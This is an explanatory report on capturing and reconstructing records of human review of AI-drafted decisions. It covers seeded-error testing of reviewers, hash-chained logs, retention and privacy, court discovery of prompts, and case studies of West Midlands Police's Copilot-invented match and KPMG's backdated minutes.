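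The lender can use a catch rate to estimate how likely an unchanged approval is to be correct. If 100 of 2,000 real memos contain a stale figure, and reviewers catch 75 of those and leave all the correct memos alone, they approve 1,925 memos unchanged, of which 25 are wrong. The share of wrong memos falls from 5% before review to 1.3% among the unchanged approvals. At the lower and upper ends of the catch rate's range, it would be 1.9% and 0.8%. This is evidence about the reviewers as a group, but it can't establish whether one of them read a particular memo.

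The estimate also assumes that reviewers catch real errors as often as seeded ones, which may not be true. People tend to overlook things that they rarely find. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that people searching cluttered images for objects missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If a lender seeds one memo in ten and the AI makes a real mistake in one in a hundred, the test may overstate how many real errors reviewers catch. Seeding fewer memos makes the test more realistic, but it takes longer. Reviewers who learn to recognise the kinds of errors the lender usually seeds will also do better on the test than on real memos, so someone needs to keep writing new ones.

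### Keeping seeded errors out of live decisions

Axon puts its absurd errors into real reports. If the block failed and a squirrel reached a courtroom, the police would be embarrassed, but nobody would believe it. If a reviewer missed a false cash figure, a lender could pay out £400,000. The errors that reveal most about a reviewer's judgement are therefore the riskiest for the lender to leave in a live memo.

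The safest method is to test reviewers on closed applications. The lender changes the names, regenerates the memo, adds an error and puts the file in the normal queue, so the reviewer can't tell it from the others. The file carries a hidden test number, and the software that sends letters and payments rejects any file that has one. If a reviewer tries to phone the borrower, as a good reviewer should, the system should reveal the test, record that the reviewer had become suspicious, and close the file.

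Some planted errors only make sense in a live case, for example when a reviewer already knows the borrower. The system must then keep the clean draft, reveal the error as soon as the reviewer signs, and cancel that signature. The reviewer returns to the clean draft and signs again, and only this second signature can release the decision. This takes longer, and the false figure may still influence how the reviewer thinks about a real borrower, so the risk hardly seems worth taking for a loan.

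Someone outside the review team should hold the list of seeded errors, and the lender should store the results apart from its real credit files. Otherwise, an outsider might mistake a seeded error for one the AI made. The lender should tell reviewers that tests take place, but not when.

The lender should also decide beforehand what happens when a reviewer does badly on these tests. The ICO expects organisations to have a way to re-review or overturn decisions, for instance when a single reviewer has gone wrong. Suppose a reviewer misses five of six stale figures. Six tests are too few to justify disciplining anyone, but enough to justify having a colleague trace the cash figures in that reviewer's latest unchanged approvals, starting with loans the lender hasn't yet paid out.

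## Keeping the record secure, lawful and fair to reviewers

A lender relies on its own files when it questions a reviewer about missed errors or defends a loan refusal in court. The reviewer or borrower can fairly ask whether anyone has altered those files. An ordinary database offers little reassurance, because its administrator can change an entry without leaving a trace.

### How a hash chain exposes an edit

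Storing a hash beside each log entry isn't enough, because whoever edits the entry can replace its hash as well. In a hash chain, each hash also depends on the one before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is the content of entry i, h(i−1) is the hash stored with the previous entry, and H is the function that computes the new hash. The first entry has no predecessor, so the system uses a fixed value, such as zero, in place of the previous hash.

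Readers can check a toy version of H by hand, though it is far too weak for real use. It multiplies the previous hash by 3, adds the number in the new entry and keeps the last three digits. In this example, the log for the invented loan case has three entries, with amounts in thousands of pounds. In the second entry, the reviewer meant to enter 330 from the newer accounts but typed 303.

| Entry | Number | Calculation | Stored hash | Hash if 303 becomes 330 |
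|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The AI's cash figure | 480 | 3 × 0 + 480 = 480 | 480 | 480 |
| 2. The reviewer's note | 303 | 3 × 480 + 303 = 1,743 | 743 | 770 |
| 3. Refusal of the loan | 400 | 3 × 743 + 400 = 2,629 | 629 | 710 |

A year later the business complains, and an employee quietly corrects the typing error. Anyone who recalculates the second hash now gets 770, but the log has 743. If the employee changes 743 to 770, the third hash is wrong, because it should now be 710 and the log has 629. To hide the edit, the employee has to recompute every hash from the edited entry to the end of the log.

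The honest way to correct the note is to add a fourth entry. Shahid and colleagues apply the same rule in CHAP, their proposed record format. Even a rollback, which returns the work to an earlier state, adds a corrective entry and leaves the history in place.

In the toy version, 303 and 1,303 produce the same hash, so a forger could swap one for the other. Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, whose output is 64 characters long. SHA-256 is designed to make it infeasible to find two texts that share a hash.

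A strong hash function doesn't stop the employee from recomputing the whole chain, though. A computer can do that for half a million entries in about a second, and the new chain will be consistent. So the lender has to give a recent hash to someone outside its control, such as its auditor. If the auditor holds 629 and the chain now produces 710 for the same entry, somebody has rewritten the chain. The hash covers every earlier entry, and the auditor can't read the memo from it.

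If the lender lodges a hash once a day, an insider can still rewrite up to a day's entries. The lodged hash also reveals whether someone has deleted the latest entries. The chain alone can't reveal this, because a shortened chain is still valid. A lender could keep two chains and show one to its auditor and the other to a court. To prevent this, Shahid and colleagues recommend an external log with witnesses the lender doesn't control.

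### Signatures, clocks and logins

A hash chain doesn't establish who wrote an entry, so each reviewer also needs a private key, a secret number that their device uses to sign entries. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The person who runs the log then can't invent an approval in a reviewer's name without that reviewer's private key. If the IT department keeps everyone's private keys on one server, its administrators could sign as any reviewer.

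Digital signatures don't prevent backdating. A reviewer could set a computer's clock back and sign a reason written after a complaint so that it appears to predate the complaint, much as KPMG auditors in the UK created minutes of past meetings for inspectors. An outside timestamping service prevents this by signing the entry's hash and the time from its own clock. The timestamp proves that the text existed by that time, though the reviewer might have written it days earlier.

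Each reviewer also needs their own login. If three people share the account "credit-team", the log can't show which of them declined the loan. The lender doesn't need fingerprints to identify them. In February 2024, the ICO ordered Serco Leisure and associated trusts to stop using facial recognition and fingerprint scans to record attendance. The scans covered more than 2,000 employees at 38 leisure centres, where ID cards or fobs would have been enough.

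| Attack | What prevents or exposes it | What someone could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Edit an old entry | Hash chain | Recompute the chain |
| Recompute the chain | Recent hash lodged with an outsider | Rewrite entries made since then |
| Write an entry in a reviewer's name | Personal signature | Steal the private key |
| Backdate an entry | Outside timestamp | Submit an old text late |
| Hide behind a colleague | Individual login | Borrow a password |
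| Submit an old approval again | Unique entry number and a link to the latest hash | Get the reviewer to approve again without reading |

None of these measures tests whether an entry is true. CHAP's threat model, its list of attacks and defences, excludes anyone who chooses to "lie within the schema". Its examples are a person who approves an AI's work without reading it and an AI agent that invents a citation. The chain preserves a false entry, such as "checked against the accounts", as securely as a true one. It also can't recover what nobody logged, such as a phone call in which a manager told the reviewer to refuse the loan.

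### Where the standards stand

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has a working group, SCITT, on outside logs of this kind. A company signs a statement and registers it with a transparency service, which returns a receipt that others can check. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) sets out the overall design and became a Proposed Standard in June. The specification for the programming interface is with the editors who prepare IETF documents for publication, according to the group's document list, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*.

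The list also has 39 related drafts, none of them an agreed standard. Many propose ways to record what AI agents do, including actions they refuse and permissions they receive. One is a two-page notice that its author has abandoned the idea. CHAP can optionally use SCITT. A lender that wants an outside witness sooner can email a hash to its auditor every evening.

ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard in preparation on what AI systems should log. The draft that ISO/IEC (2025) put to a vote groups the events that trigger a log entry into three types: system operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. Human oversight includes manual interventions, so an override would seem to belong there. According to the draft's introduction, developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running, so a lender should expect to revise its list of fields after the first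 few months.

*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft by June, while a European companion, prEN 18229-1, was open for comment. In mid-November, the German standards body's *Artificial intelligence* page still listed its version of ISO/IEC 24970 as a project. The European companion could matter more to firms under the EU's AI Act, because once the EU recognises such a standard, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the Act's logging requirements. A supplier that already advertises compliance with "the EU logging standard" should be able to say which draft it means.

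### Deleting text without breaking the chain

Making a log harder to change also makes it harder to delete personal data from it. UK and EU data protection law requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it only as long as necessary. The borrower in the loan case is a company, but the file probably names its directors and any guarantors, and it certainly names the reviewer. If the log contained the full memo, removing one director's details would break the chain from that entry onwards.

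Shahid and colleagues recommend keeping sensitive text out of the log. The log entry holds the memo's hash and its address in a separate store. The lender can delete the memo from the store without changing the entry, so the chain still passes its checks. An outsider could then establish that the memo existed, who signed it and when, but not what it said. Shahid and colleagues concede that their draft doesn't fully solve the confidentiality problem.

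A hash of a short text can reveal the text. If an entry holds the hash of a cash figure below £1 million, rounded to the nearest thousand, an employee can hash all 1,000 possible figures and see which one matches. The system should add a long random number to the text before hashing it, store that number with the text and delete both together.

The log still contains reviewers' logins and working times, so it also needs a deletion date. The lender could close the log each year and start the next one from its final hash. Once every file from a year has expired, the lender can delete that year's log without breaking the chain in later logs.

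Some of the evidence may never reach the lender's store. Piernot observes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model version, the prompt or the documents it retrieved. Suppliers update and replace their models, so these details may be impossible to recover later.

A court can also suspend deletion. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had asked it to delete. The New York Times and other publishers wanted them as evidence in a copyright case. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations under the order ended that September. A lender needs a way to stop automatic deletion of a single file when someone complains or threatens to sue, and to restart it afterwards.

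### When an audit trail becomes staff surveillance

A log of every page a reviewer opened, kept as evidence about the loan, also records that person's working day. *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a European Court of Human Rights case, concerned a sales engineer whose employer had asked him to open a Yahoo Messenger account for customers' enquiries. The company monitored the account for about a week, then presented him with a 45-page transcript that included messages to his brother and his fiancée. It dismissed him for breaking its ban on personal use.

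The court found, by 11 votes to 6, that Romania had failed to protect his privacy. Although he knew that the company banned personal messages, the Romanian courts hadn't established whether it had told him beforehand about the nature and extent of the monitoring, or whether it could have used less intrusive methods.

In December 2024, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined a property company €40,000 over its monitoring of staff. The company's software, which was closer to a review log, took regular screenshots and recorded inactivity when an employee didn't touch the keyboard or mouse for a set period of 3 to 15 minutes. The company could deduct unexplained inactivity from pay. The CNIL objected that employees may be working during those minutes, such as in a meeting or on the phone. The company had also failed to assess the risks to its staff in advance, and several people shared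 the administrator account.

The lender can avoid most of these problems by recording activity only within the credit file, taking no screenshots, and telling reviewers in advance what it logs, why, and who can see it. It should assess the effect on reviewers before it starts logging.

The lender should then keep to the purposes it has announced. If it later turned reading times into a speed ranking like Cigna's, reviewers would also have a reason to hurry.

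Reviewers can benefit from the log too. Suppose the reviewer had objected to the £480,000 and a manager had approved the loan anyway. If the business then defaulted, the reviewer would want the objection on file, with a timestamp that nobody could change. Reviewers should therefore be able to see their own entries, add an explanation and respond before a manager uses the log against them.

### What an opponent can demand

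The other side in a lawsuit can obtain saved drafts, prompts and comments in some cases. US courts have recently had to decide when this applies to exchanges with AI. Much of the argument concerns work-product protection, which covers material prepared for litigation. The US law firm Arnold & Porter finds in *The Emerging Framework on AI Prompts, Privilege, and Discovery* (2026) that the outcome depends mostly on who wrote the prompts, why, and under what terms of service.

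| Ruling | Who used the AI, and why | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Concord v. Anthropic*, California, May 2025 | Lawyers investigating for a case | Work product covered prompts and outputs |
| *Warner v. Gilbarco*, Michigan, February 2026 | A worker without a lawyer, preparing a discrimination claim | Court refused the employer's request |
| *United States v. Heppner*, New York, February 2026 | A criminal defendant using a public AI service without a lawyer's direction | No protection for 31 documents |
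| *Tate Group v. Legacy*, Texas, June 2026 | A principal of a company involved in the case | Work product covered the chats, but not the evidence shared with ChatGPT |
| *Assini v. Hayward*, New York, June 2026 | A defendant without a lawyer, preparing his case | Court blocked a demand to the AI provider |
| *Conservation Law Foundation v. Equilon*, Connecticut, November 2026 | An expert witness's team, selecting documents | Court ordered disclosure of the prompts |

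Failing to keep prompts can cause problems in litigation, as the Connecticut case shows. An environmental group is suing over a fuel terminal in New Haven. Its expert, the historian of science Naomi Oreskes, described using "AI as a sieve" to find relevant documents. A research assistant ran the search with GPT-4o, and the group said nobody had stored the experimental prompts. In May 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the group to disclose the prompts that Oreskes or her team had used.

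In November a district judge upheld the order and added a second ground for it, according to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026). Prompts that determine which documents an expert reads are part of the basis for the expert's opinion, so they belong with the report. The group has until 18 December to comply, but no complete record of the prompts exists.

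These rulings offer a lender little protection for its everyday credit memos. The protected users were preparing for litigation, whereas the AI in the loan case drafted a memo for a business decision. Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026) says the analysis "changes entirely" for business decision-making. Companies can still resist excessive requests. Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* reports that when Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued the image generator Midjourney, a magistrate judge ordered the studios to produce some data on their own use of AI but rejected Midjourney's broader requests.

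The US rulings don't bind English courts, but litigation privilege in England is similarly limited to documents that people create mainly for a lawsuit they already expect. The lender should assume that a borrower who sues can ask for the AI's draft, the prompt and the reviewer's comments.

People named in the file may be able to see what it says about them without suing. In *Nowak* (2017), a trainee accountant in Ireland who had failed an exam asked for his script under data protection law. The EU's Court of Justice held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. By the same reasoning, if a reviewer writes "the owner seems evasive" about a guarantor, the guarantor may be able to read it.

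### Short or full retention

Lawyers who favour short retention worry about remarks that look bad out of context. Spencer Fane describes an opponent's AI chat log as a "tantalizing target", a candid record of abandoned theories and admitted weaknesses. Axon gave a similar reason for not storing Draft One's original drafts. Reviewers who expect hostile readers may write less, or phone a colleague instead. Full records also cost money to search. If a dispute covered 2,000 memos with four saved versions each, a lawyer spending five minutes on each version would need about 667 hours.

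The best argument for keeping everything is that the lender may need the evidence itself, starting with the AI draft. As the Connecticut order shows, failing to store something doesn't remove the duty to disclose it. Deletion can also look like concealment. Under the US federal rules, if a party destroys electronic evidence to keep it from an opponent, the judge can tell the jury to assume that the evidence was unfavourable.

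Full retention is better for the draft, sources, changes and reasons in any decision that someone may contest. The case for short retention is stronger for page-by-page activity logs, which are more intrusive and reveal less about the decision. Either way, the lender should set the schedule before any dispute and apply it to every file, because people won't trust a schedule that deletes only the memos that look bad for the lender.

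The effect on candour is harder to judge, because the rulings settle who may read a comment but don't show what reviewers stop writing as a result. A frank comment often helps the lender. For example, "I don't trust this cash figure", followed by a correction, is evidence that the reviewer challenged the AI's analysis. The same comment followed by an approval and no reply would be damaging, but the lender's real mistake would be ignoring the comment. Reviewers can be frank about figures without making unnecessary remarks about people.

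### Choices for the loan case

The invented lender could divide its record into four parts:

| Part of the record | Who can see it | Purpose | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI draft, prompt, accounts, changes, reasons and signed memo | The reviewer, their manager, complaints staff and auditors | To explain, correct or defend the decision | Six and a half years after refusal |
| Sources opened and total reading time | The reviewer, a quality checker outside their team, and auditors | To establish whether a proper review was possible | The same |
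| Page-by-page activity | The reviewer and the quality checker | To ask about implausible approvals | Three months |
| Hashes, pointers, logins and times | The log's administrator and auditors | To detect alterations | Until every file from that year has expired |

The first period is the usual six-year limit on claims in England plus six months, because a claimant can file on the last day and then normally has four months to serve the claim. If the lender had approved the loan, the period would run from the end of the loan.

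The three-month limit means that when the business complains after a year, the lender will know that the reviewer opened both sets of accounts and had the memo open for twelve minutes in total, but not which page they were reading at 10:14. That loss is reasonable because the page-by-page log couldn't prove that the reviewer had understood the page.

The log's administrator shouldn't be a reviewer or manage one, and the system should record everyone who opens a file. The lender should ban the use of reading times to set pay, bonuses or rankings. If it suspects a reviewer of misconduct, someone outside their management line should approve any search of the reviewer's entries, state the reason in writing and limit the search to the relevant files.

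## Rebuilding the record afterwards, and how that compares with capture

None of these safeguards helps when someone questions a decision that the lender never properly recorded. The lender then has to reconstruct the review from whatever evidence survives. Even a lender with a good system will sometimes have to do this, because the system failed that day or the complaint is about a phone call that no form covered.

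A reconstruction is honest if readers can tell which parts of it date from the review and which parts someone wrote later.

### How to rebuild a review honestly

Suppose the lender in the invented loan case had no audit trail, only the AI's memo and the reviewer's revised version, attached to two emails. When the business complains a year later, the lender asks someone outside the reviewer's team to find out what happened.

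The investigator should start by preserving the evidence, which means suspending automatic deletion for the mailboxes concerned, copying every version of the memo with its original dates, and collecting any notebooks. The AI tool's own history is easy to forget. Kent Police, for example, keep the prompts that staff type into Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, for as long as they keep those users' emails. The software also saves a copy of each document a user attaches, and the force can view the prompts for an investigation. If the lender's AI service works similarly, the prompt behind the memo may still exist, but it may soon be deleted.

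Next, the investigator builds a timeline. Each entry needs two dates, one for the event and one for the evidence of it. Without the second date, a statement that someone made last week about a call last March looks as old as the call. For the invented loan, the timeline might look like this:

| Event | When it happened | Evidence | When the evidence dates from |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's memo reaches the reviewer | 3 March, 09:15 | Email with the memo attached | The same minute |
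| The reviewer phones the borrower for nine minutes | 3 March, 10:40 | The phone system's list of calls | The same day |
| The reviewer learns of the acquisition | 3 March, probably during the call | Interview with the reviewer | 16 March, a year later |
| The reviewer sends the corrected memo | 3 March, 14:20 | Email with the new version attached | The same minute |
| The manager agrees to refuse the loan | Unknown | None found | |

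When sources conflict, the investigator should normally prefer the one made closest to the event. A recording of the call would be best, followed by notes the reviewer took during it, an email from that afternoon and, last, an interview a year later. This ranking is only a starting point, because an early source can still be biased. A reviewer who wanted to refuse the loan could have written a slanted email five minutes after the call. The investigator also needs to check whether the sources are independent. If three emails from different people all repeat what the reviewer told a colleague, they give only the reviewer's account.

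The investigator should interview the reviewer and the manager separately, because people absorb each other's memories. In a 2003 experiment, Gabbert, Memon and Allan showed pairs of people the same event filmed from different angles, so each saw details the other couldn't. Of those who then discussed the event with their partner, 71% later reported at least one detail they had only heard about. If the manager mentions the acquisition in the corridor, the reviewer could come to sincerely remember the two of them discussing it a year ago.

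The investigator should begin each interview with open questions, such as "What did you do after the memo arrived?", and show the reviewer the emails and the timeline only afterwards. The interview notes should record the two stages separately, because what the reviewer recalls before seeing an email can corroborate it, but what they recall afterwards may come from the email.

The last row of the timeline should remain a gap. The investigator can include "3 March, late afternoon" as an estimate, explaining that the manager usually signs papers then, but should also list the places they searched without finding anything.

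Everything people write during the reconstruction must state its author, date and basis, much as auditing standards require for late additions to a file. The missing reason for the refusal could be labelled: "Written by the reviewer on 16 March, a year after the decision, from memory and two emails. We found no note of the call." The reason belongs in a separate document, so that nobody later mistakes it for part of the original memo.

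### West Midlands Police and the match that never took place

In October 2025, a safety advisory group in Birmingham, which advises the local council on safety at events, considered a football match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. On 16 October, the group followed a recommendation from West Midlands Police and decided that Maccabi's fans should get no tickets. The police had relied heavily on accounts of disorder in Amsterdam, where Maccabi had played Ajax a year earlier. After public criticism, the group met again on 24 October to reconsider, this time with a written police report. The report described Maccabi's most recent UK match as one against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but that match never took place.

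The Home Secretary asked the police inspectorate to investigate. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter dated 14 January, gave the preliminary findings. By then the inspectors had received about 200 relevant documents, carried out 20 interviews, and reviewed recordings and papers from four police planning meetings and two meetings of the safety group.

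Even with all this, the inspectors could not establish exactly what Dutch commanders had told West Midlands Police in a video meeting on 1 October, which nobody had recorded. The officer who attended told them he had taken notes by hand, turned them into an email and thrown the notes away. The inspectors read the email, but other documents and people's accounts varied.

The records and later accounts disagreed about how many police officers were deployed in Amsterdam. The police report gave the figure as 5,000, but West Midlands Police's own records of what the Dutch had said put it at about 2,000. The Dutch commanders told the inspectors that they had deployed 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with an Israel match in Paris. The former chief constable, Craig Guildford, later called the 5,000 a "professional assumption", according to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi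 Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs. With a recording, anyone could have quickly checked which number the Dutch had given for which city.

MPs could establish more where the two forces agreed. The Dutch police confirmed to the Home Affairs Committee that they had said they would not want Maccabi to play in Amsterdam again. But they explained that they had been referring to the confrontation between the fans and local people, not just the fans' behaviour. MPs could confirm the remark when reconstructing the record, but by then the two forces disagreed about what it had meant.

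The inspectors also heard contradictory accounts of where the West Ham match came from. Guildford told them the force had not used AI to prepare the report. Another interviewee said the match came from a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination". Guildford had told MPs on 1 December that it came from "social media scraping", and on 6 January that it came from a Google search. On 12 January, 80 days after the safety group had considered the report, he wrote to correct this and confirmed that the source was Copilot.

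The Home Affairs Committee concluded that Guildford had not meant to mislead it. Nobody had told him about Copilot before the January hearing, although others in the force knew by then. MPs still criticised him for not finding out, because they had asked about AI on 1 December.

If the police had drafted the report in a system that saved the source of each statement, they could have answered the question on the first day. But such a system records only what people do inside it, and the committee saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised. The force had a written policy on permitted uses of Copilot by 17 September, according to minutes that The JC, a Jewish newspaper, reported. A staff member who used the tool against the rules might well have pasted the result into the report without a source. The inspectors learned about the use of Copilot from an interview.

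### What the recordings settled

The inspectors had much less trouble with the safety group's meetings on 7 and 16 October, because they could watch or listen to them. Cooke found no material inaccuracy in the police commander's briefing on 7 October, apart from another officer's mistake about how many flags people had burned. The briefing on 16 October, when the group made its decision, did not contain the errors that appeared in the written report.

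They could also compare the recording with what the police said later. On 16 October the group based its advice on a range of factors, including the potential for protest. But in a video for officers working at the match, the commander said that the decisions were "specifically regarding the behaviour of travelling Maccabi fans". Cooke attributed this to carelessness, not deliberate distortion. An investigator who had only the later video would have recorded the wrong reason for the ban.

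Written minutes were less decisive. Guildford said that on 8 October, at the end of a meeting about something else, he had told the Home Secretary that the force had recommended a ban. The minutes record only that a ban was being considered, and the Home Secretary denied that anyone had told her definitively. Minutes from the day are better evidence than either person's memory three months later, but the minute-taker was summarising and could not have known that the difference between "recommended" and "being considered" would matter.

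The inspectors could not get everything from the recordings either. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, had influenced the police. He also thought that the errors in the written report would have been in the commanders' minds on 16 October, though nobody mentioned them aloud. Both judgements are reasonable, but they depend on comparing documents and interviewing people.

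By August 2026, the police conduct watchdog had examined more than 600 pieces of evidence about the same events and had told Guildford, three officers and a staff member that it was investigating their conduct. The staff member is alleged to have taken inaccurate information from AI searches and done nothing to keep it out of briefings. These notices are not findings, and disciplinary proceedings may not follow.

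In its announcement, the watchdog (IOPC, 2026) said the report of 24 October had "underpinned the decision to ban Maccabi fans". According to the inspectors' timeline, the group had made its original decision eight days earlier and used the report when it reconsidered. The difference affects how much harm the invented match could have done. Investigators who write "the decision" without a date make this kind of confusion more likely.

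The Home Affairs Committee traced more of the claims about Amsterdam to a Copilot query, including some in a letter that the police sent on 10 October. The force has since barred AI from similar intelligence work, according to Police Professional's *Former WMP chief constable investigated for gross misconduct* (2026). The ban may prevent another invented match, but the police needed better notes whether or not they used AI. It would not have saved the notes of the call with the Dutch, and the inspectors found that officers had written up several important matters long after the event. *Internal Audit Annual Report 2025/26* (Joyce, 2026) did not cover the football operation, but it identified poor record keeping as a common cause of problems elsewhere in the force.

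### Why KPMG's minutes were misconduct

In 2017, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, inspected KPMG's audit of the construction company Carillion. The inspectors received minutes of meetings between KPMG's main audit team and its overseas auditors, presented as minutes written at the time of the audit. KPMG staff had created them several months later, during the inspection, according to the regulator's barristers in QEB Hollis Whiteman's *The Executive Counsel to the FRC v KPMG*. A junior auditor had copied the text into an old document on his manager's instructions. A disciplinary tribunal saw "no other conceivable reason" for this than to pass the minutes off as notes from the time, City AM reported in *Junior KPMG auditor ‘should have questioned’ manager’s instructions, tribunal says*.

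The FRC's *Sanctions against KPMG and others in connection with Regenersis & Carillion audits* (2022) records that KPMG was fined £14.4 million. The fine would have been £20 million if the firm had not reported itself, cooperated and admitted liability. The case also covered a spreadsheet from the Carillion audit and a working paper from the audit of another company, Regenersis.

The false claim about when staff had made the minutes was enough by itself for a finding of misconduct. The regulator also accused three of the auditors of misconduct over what the minutes contained, but the tribunal found that allegation not proved. This doesn't establish that the minutes were accurate.

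Minutes written during an audit show an inspector what the auditors discussed and that they recorded it before anyone came to check. Minutes written for the inspection can show only what was discussed, and not very reliably. If the KPMG staff had headed the same text "Written during the inspection, from memory", it would have been an honest reconstruction. The heading would also have revealed that the original file had no minutes, which they presumably wanted to avoid.

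Dates can also show that work was done too late to affect a decision. In a later case over the Carillion audits themselves, the FRC's *Sanctions against KPMG LLP, KPMG Audit plc and two former partners* (2023) found that staff had completed some audit procedures more than six weeks after the date on the signed audit report, so those procedures could not have informed it. Likewise, if the reviewer in the invented loan case had opened the newer accounts only after the refusal letter went out, the refusal would still be correct, but the file should not give the check as the reason for it.

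The false minutes came to light only because KPMG told the regulator about them. *The FRC Disciplinary Tribunal's Decision in KPMG* (Highley, Bubb Humfryes and Grantham, 2023) quotes the tribunal as calling the emails and other documents from the time "fundamental" to its decisions. The tribunal was also reconstructing events, which it could do because people had discussed the minutes by email while making them.

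A lender can remove some of the temptation by using software that lets reviewers add late entries that are clearly labelled as late. A reviewer who finds an empty reason field the day before an inspection can then fill it honestly.

### What people remember once they know the outcome

Honest witnesses also get the past wrong, particularly once they know how things turned out. Before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were, and later asked the same students to recall their estimates. When students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had, an error known as hindsight bias.

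A reviewer who knows that the cash figure was out of date may therefore sincerely remember doubting it from the start, even if they did not. If the lender had approved the loan and lost £400,000, several colleagues might also sincerely remember having doubts.

The investigator is prone to the same bias. In another experiment from 1975, Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. Those who were told a supposed outcome rated it more likely than those who weren't, even when he asked them to answer as though they did not know it. An investigator who already knows about the acquisition will likewise see the stale cash figure as a mistake that any competent reviewer should have caught. One remedy is to give the original memo and accounts, mixed with other files, to a few reviewers from another team without telling them what happened. If most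 of them also miss the error, the lender should examine the task before blaming the original reviewer.

Interviews are also a poor way to find out how long people spent on something or how often they did it. Parry and colleagues (2021) pooled studies that compared people's own estimates of their phone and other digital media use with logs from their devices. The correlation was 0.38, where 1 would mean that the estimates and the logs rose and fell exactly together. Differences in people's estimates therefore accounted for only about 14% (0.38 squared) of the variation in logged use. A reviewer would hardly find it easier to recall how many minutes they spent on one memo out of forty a year ago, although phone use may be unusually hard to add up because it is spread over the day.

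Reasons are even harder to reconstruct, because nobody else can observe them. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. People missed most of the swaps and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had.

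That experiment also raises doubts about capture, because the participants were explaining a choice they had made seconds before. A reviewer who types a reason at the time may be inventing it too. Capture still preserves one version of the reason, so a later account can't replace it unnoticed.

### Timelines assembled by AI

AI tools can do much of the searching. Suppose a dispute involves 3,000 emails. A person who spends 30 seconds on each needs 25 hours. An AI system can read them in minutes and propose a timeline with, say, 40 entries. If the investigator spends two minutes checking each entry against its source, that takes 80 minutes.

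The AI may also find messages that a keyword search would miss. A search for "acquisition" won't find an email that says "since they bought the Leeds business", but a language model can recognise that the email refers to an acquisition. It can do the same with meeting transcripts, which are tedious to read and seldom use the words an investigator would search for.

However, the AI may invent an entry, as Copilot invented a match. It may also mistake the date of a forwarded email for the date of the original, or describe a suggestion as a decision. Each entry should therefore link to the exact passage behind it. A person should open every link and keep any quotation without a working link out of the timeline.

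Checking the 40 entries doesn't find relevant emails that the AI left out. To look for those, the investigator can read a random 200 of the remaining 2,960 emails, which takes another 100 minutes. If none of the 200 is relevant, a rule of thumb gives a maximum rate of 3 ÷ 200, or 1.5%, with 95% confidence, so up to 44 of the 2,960 could still be relevant. The investigator could reasonably accept this for a minor complaint, but in a court case a single missing email may affect the outcome.

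An AI rebuilding a record can join events with causal links that no source supports, and these are easy to overlook. In the invented loan case, it could write that the reviewer phoned the borrower "and therefore" corrected the cash figure. Both events have sources, but no source shows that the call led to the correction. The reviewer might have found the newer accounts before the call. A language model asked for a clear story will tend to supply such links. It is safer to ask for separate entries with no connecting text, and to have the model mark periods for which it found nothing.

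An AI-written summary of a meeting needs similar care. Even if it was written the same afternoon, the recording or full transcript should rank above it. The timeline is also an AI draft, so the investigator should keep the first version and record what they changed. Otherwise the lender's investigation will itself involve an undocumented AI-assisted decision.

### Where reconstruction does better

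Capture collects answers to questions that somebody thought of in advance, and few forms have a field for people the author didn't consult. An investigator can ask new questions afterwards. The inspectors in Birmingham found that the police had consulted only Dutch colleagues, although Maccabi had played more recently in other countries, and that the force had not consulted local Jewish representatives until after it had recommended the ban.

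An investigator can also interview people outside the organisation that made the decision. The police file could at best have held an accurate note of what their officer understood the Dutch to say. The inspectors went to the Dutch commanders and learned that the 5,000 officers were for a different match. In the invented loan case, the borrower might explain that it had told the lender about the acquisition months earlier, and that a colleague of the reviewer had forgotten to pass it on. The reviewer's log would not include this, even if it were a complete and correct record of the review.

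Motives may also be easier to establish afterwards than to record as the work is done. A log can establish that someone created a set of minutes during an inspection, but the KPMG tribunal needed the surrounding emails and five weeks of hearings to find out whether they meant to deceive anybody. A reviewer who refused a loan because a manager had hinted that they should is unlikely to choose that reason from a menu, but may admit it in an interview.

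### What each method costs

Capture adds a small cost to every decision, whereas reconstruction is expensive but needed for only a few. For example, a hypothetical organisation makes 10,000 AI-assisted decisions a year, and an hour of anyone's time costs £60. A capture system costs £60,000 to build and adds 40 seconds to each decision. People later question 1% of the decisions, and without the system, each of those takes six hours to reconstruct.

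- Capture: 10,000 × 40 seconds is about 111 hours, or £6,667 a year.
- Reconstruction: 100 cases × 6 hours is 600 hours, or £36,000 a year.

Capture saves £29,333 a year, so it recovers the £60,000 in about two years. The result depends heavily on how many decisions people question:

| Share questioned | Cases a year | Yearly cost of reconstruction | Yearly cost of capture | Time to recover £60,000 |
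|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | £3,600 | £6,667 | Never |
| 0.2% | 20 | £7,200 | £6,667 | About 113 years |
| 0.5% | 50 | £18,000 | £6,667 | 5.3 years |
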